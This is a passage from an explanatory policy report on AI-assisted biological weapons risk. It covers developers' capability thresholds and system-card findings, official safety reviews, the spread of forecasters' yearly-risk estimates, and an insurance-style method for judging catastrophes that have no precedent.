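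These thresholds concern what a model can do and leave out how many people would want to use it for an attack, so a model could pass one while the yearly risk stayed very low. Righetti tries to connect the thresholds to yearly risk. He values the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion, which he considers enough to meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm".

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Its policy requires the higher level whenever the company can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold, and Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some relevant tests. The protections included filters that check conversations as they happen and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.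 Anthropic said it might relax them if further testing proved reassuring.

OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. A member of staff, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification in almost the same words. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning under the company's own scheme.

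### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

These decisions are evidence that the companies were worried and uncertain, though many people have since cited them as proof that chatbots can help someone make a biological weapon. A company that "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability has not shown that the model lacks it, which may be because the model is dangerous or because the tests are weak. Active Site's trial, for example, could not rule out either that AI doubled novices' chance of success or that AI halved it.

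Precaution is still reasonable. If a filter adds a few per cent to the cost of running a model and the harm might be an epidemic, it would be foolish to wait for certainty. But the decision to install the filter depends on the possible harm as well as the evidence, so outsiders can't infer the probability of harm from that decision.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, its highest level. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model "meets our Critical threshold", meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The second statement is a finding about what the model can do, and the companies reported nothing so definite about biology in 2025.

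### What the newest system cards report

By September 2026 Anthropic's language about novices had become stronger, though not consistently so. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, deals with two thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
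- **New weapons:** the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a weapon that doesn't yet exist.

In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has reached the first threshold. In the detailed section, it says this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models as having reached the threshold. After the automated tests, it concludes only that the model "may" have reached it. Accounts of Anthropic's view will therefore differ depending on which passage they quote.

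Anthropic went further in an August article about its biology filters, writing that its assessments "show" that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities that person could not find elsewhere. It judged, with some uncertainty, that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, gives "limited" help to people who lack the ability to develop such weapons.

The automated tests support the claim about knowledge much better than the claim about what a novice could accomplish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert average of 0.22. It also passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on both long virology exercises. All these tests measure the model working alone.

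Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has not reached the threshold for new weapons. Biology experts who tried to develop attack scenarios with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. No expert gave it the top score, which means it helps as much as a world-leading expert would. The model produced few new ideas, and its first plans were too optimistic.

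It also made errors that knowledgeable users caught but other users carried forward, just as some of Active Site's novices had followed wrong advice from older models.

One exercise gives some reason to doubt the judgement about new weapons. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without a language model.

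AI seems to have made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. But there were only five teams, the task was defensive, and the specialists weren't necessarily among the world's best, which is the threshold's standard. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision, points out that it depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. These are slow to repeat, and their results vary with the participants.

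Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the second threshold, but it restricted the model's help with advanced biology as tightly as it had for the previous model. The company calls the catastrophic risk from known weapons with its safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible". It gives no number, so it is unclear whether it agrees with the forecasters' 0.3%. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the newest version. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, everyone can use Fable with strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos.

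### Official reviews

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, finds that AI models match or exceed experts on many tests relevant to biological weapons. It cites a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. But it describes "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises the overall risk, calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed", and gives no probability of an attack.

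Earlier editions were also cautious. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. An update that October, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), concluded that AI could soon help users develop biological weapons but described the evidence as "limited and contested". The 2026 edition, published in February, doesn't include Active Site's results in its account of uplift studies. Those results appeared the same month and would have made the evidence look even more mixed. The 2026 edition also leaves open whether AI mainly helps experts or novices.

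The panel is more certain about computer crime. It finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI, and considers it very likely that AI contributed to the recent growth in phishing and deepfakes. But it can't say whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because better detection could explain some of the rise.

The UK's AI Security Institute has expressed its confidence mainly by reporting measured effects. In its study of written plans, even the low end of the confidence interval was a clear improvement, which is strong evidence that AI helped. The study doesn't estimate how often someone would carry out such a plan. To calculate a yearly risk, a government would still have to estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success in a laboratory.

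### Why the estimates diverge

The estimates differ partly because they describe different events. Righetti counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and start with an attack by at most five people. The Forecasting Research Institute set a higher death threshold but did not restrict its question to small groups.

| Source | Event | Baseline yearly risk | Yearly risk in a scenario with more capable AI |
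|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

These medians are surprisingly close, but individual estimates varied widely. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Estimates moved much closer together after forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers. This was partly because they learned from the evidence, and may also have been partly because they didn't want to stand out.

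Past events are too rare to show who is right. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only about 1.13 times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.3% as with one of 1.5%.

A forecast can be hard to score even when it comes true. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Al-Qaeda in Iraq began using crude chemical bombs in 2006, but the blast, not the chemicals, caused the deaths, so both worried experts and sceptics could claim to have been right. He also notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions using similar models.

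The number of motivated people is an especially weak input. Righetti estimates that about 3 in 10 million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year, compared with 3 in 100 million science and engineering graduates. Amodei suggests the opposite, that people with the skill are less likely to want to kill. Both could be right if people mostly attempt what they think they can do, because a biologist with a grudge would then think of viruses and an engineer would think of something else.

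Righetti assumes that AI would double the rate at which science and engineering graduates try to make a virus, and would make more of them able to do it. In his model, the number of people who could make a virus and avoid being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that seldom try. If every rate of attempts were ten times too high, the final risk would also be about ten times too high, and no laboratory trial could correct that error.

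Secrecy makes it harder to resolve such differences. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential. The 2026 edition adds that testing weapons work directly may break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers study harmless substitutes. Companies withhold information too. Anthropic published its most detailed assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), with redactions. An official who has read secret files may have good reasons for alarm or calm, but outsiders can't tell whether the files contain anything decisive.

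People who study worst cases professionally also tend to give them a lot of weight. In a forecasting tournament held before the present wave of AI models, participants estimated the chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a median of 10.25% among biorisk experts. Only about a tenth of superforecasters gave an estimate that high, and about a tenth put the chance at almost zero. The experts knew more about pathogens, but *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* points out that the organisers had recruited them partly for their work on catastrophic and existential risk. People usually choose that work because they already think the risk is large.

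The way analysts combine opinions can magnify or hide this effect. Suppose five people estimate a yearly risk of 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. Their median is 0.3%, but their mean is 2.3%, and most of the mean comes from one person. The median would be the same if that person had answered 2%. Both summaries are valid, but a policymaker who sees only one will miss how much the risk estimate depends on whether the most worried person has a good argument.

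### Estimating harm without a precedent

Insurers normally set prices from records of past accidents. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, which is a deeper problem than not knowing the probabilities. A regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver at least knows what liver damage is, but AI analysts may not have thought of the relevant disaster. They also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which *Dark Speculation* calls the "Lucretius problem".

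Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They want to move events out of the last group by repeating three steps:

1. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might prevent it.
2. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and how much damage it would do.
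3. Decision-makers combine the results.

They adapt this from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government's insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. No such attack had ever happened, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area, so they could calculate what they would owe.

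*Dark Speculation* starts from a standard insurance model in which total losses are the sum of the losses from each event. The expected loss per year is then:

Expected yearly loss = average number of events a year × average loss per event

In recorded attacks by non-state actors, biological agents killed 19 people from 1990 to 2020, or about 0.6 a year. Suppose scenario writers add an epidemic that kills a million people, and underwriters give it a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. That scenario adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than 1,600 times the recorded average. If the underwriters give it a chance of 1 in 100,000 instead, it adds ten expected deaths a year.

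The history-only figure is clearly too low if such an epidemic is possible at all. But once the story is included, almost the whole estimate depends on a probability that the underwriters had to judge without a historical record. The Atlanta exercise doesn't help much in judging that probability, because insurers were asked what the bomb would cost if it exploded, not how likely it was to explode.

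Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to curb panic as well as complacency. Detailed scenarios should help because they show everything that has to go right for the attacker. But people often find a vivid, detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Keeping the underwriters independent of the writers should reduce that bias, since the underwriters have no story of their own to defend.

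In their mathematical model, repeated speculation can produce more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone, provided the underwriters can judge the stories reasonably well. Underwriters in ordinary insurance improve by comparing their estimates with the claims that come in, but someone who puts the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.3% a year would probably go a whole career without seeing a claim.
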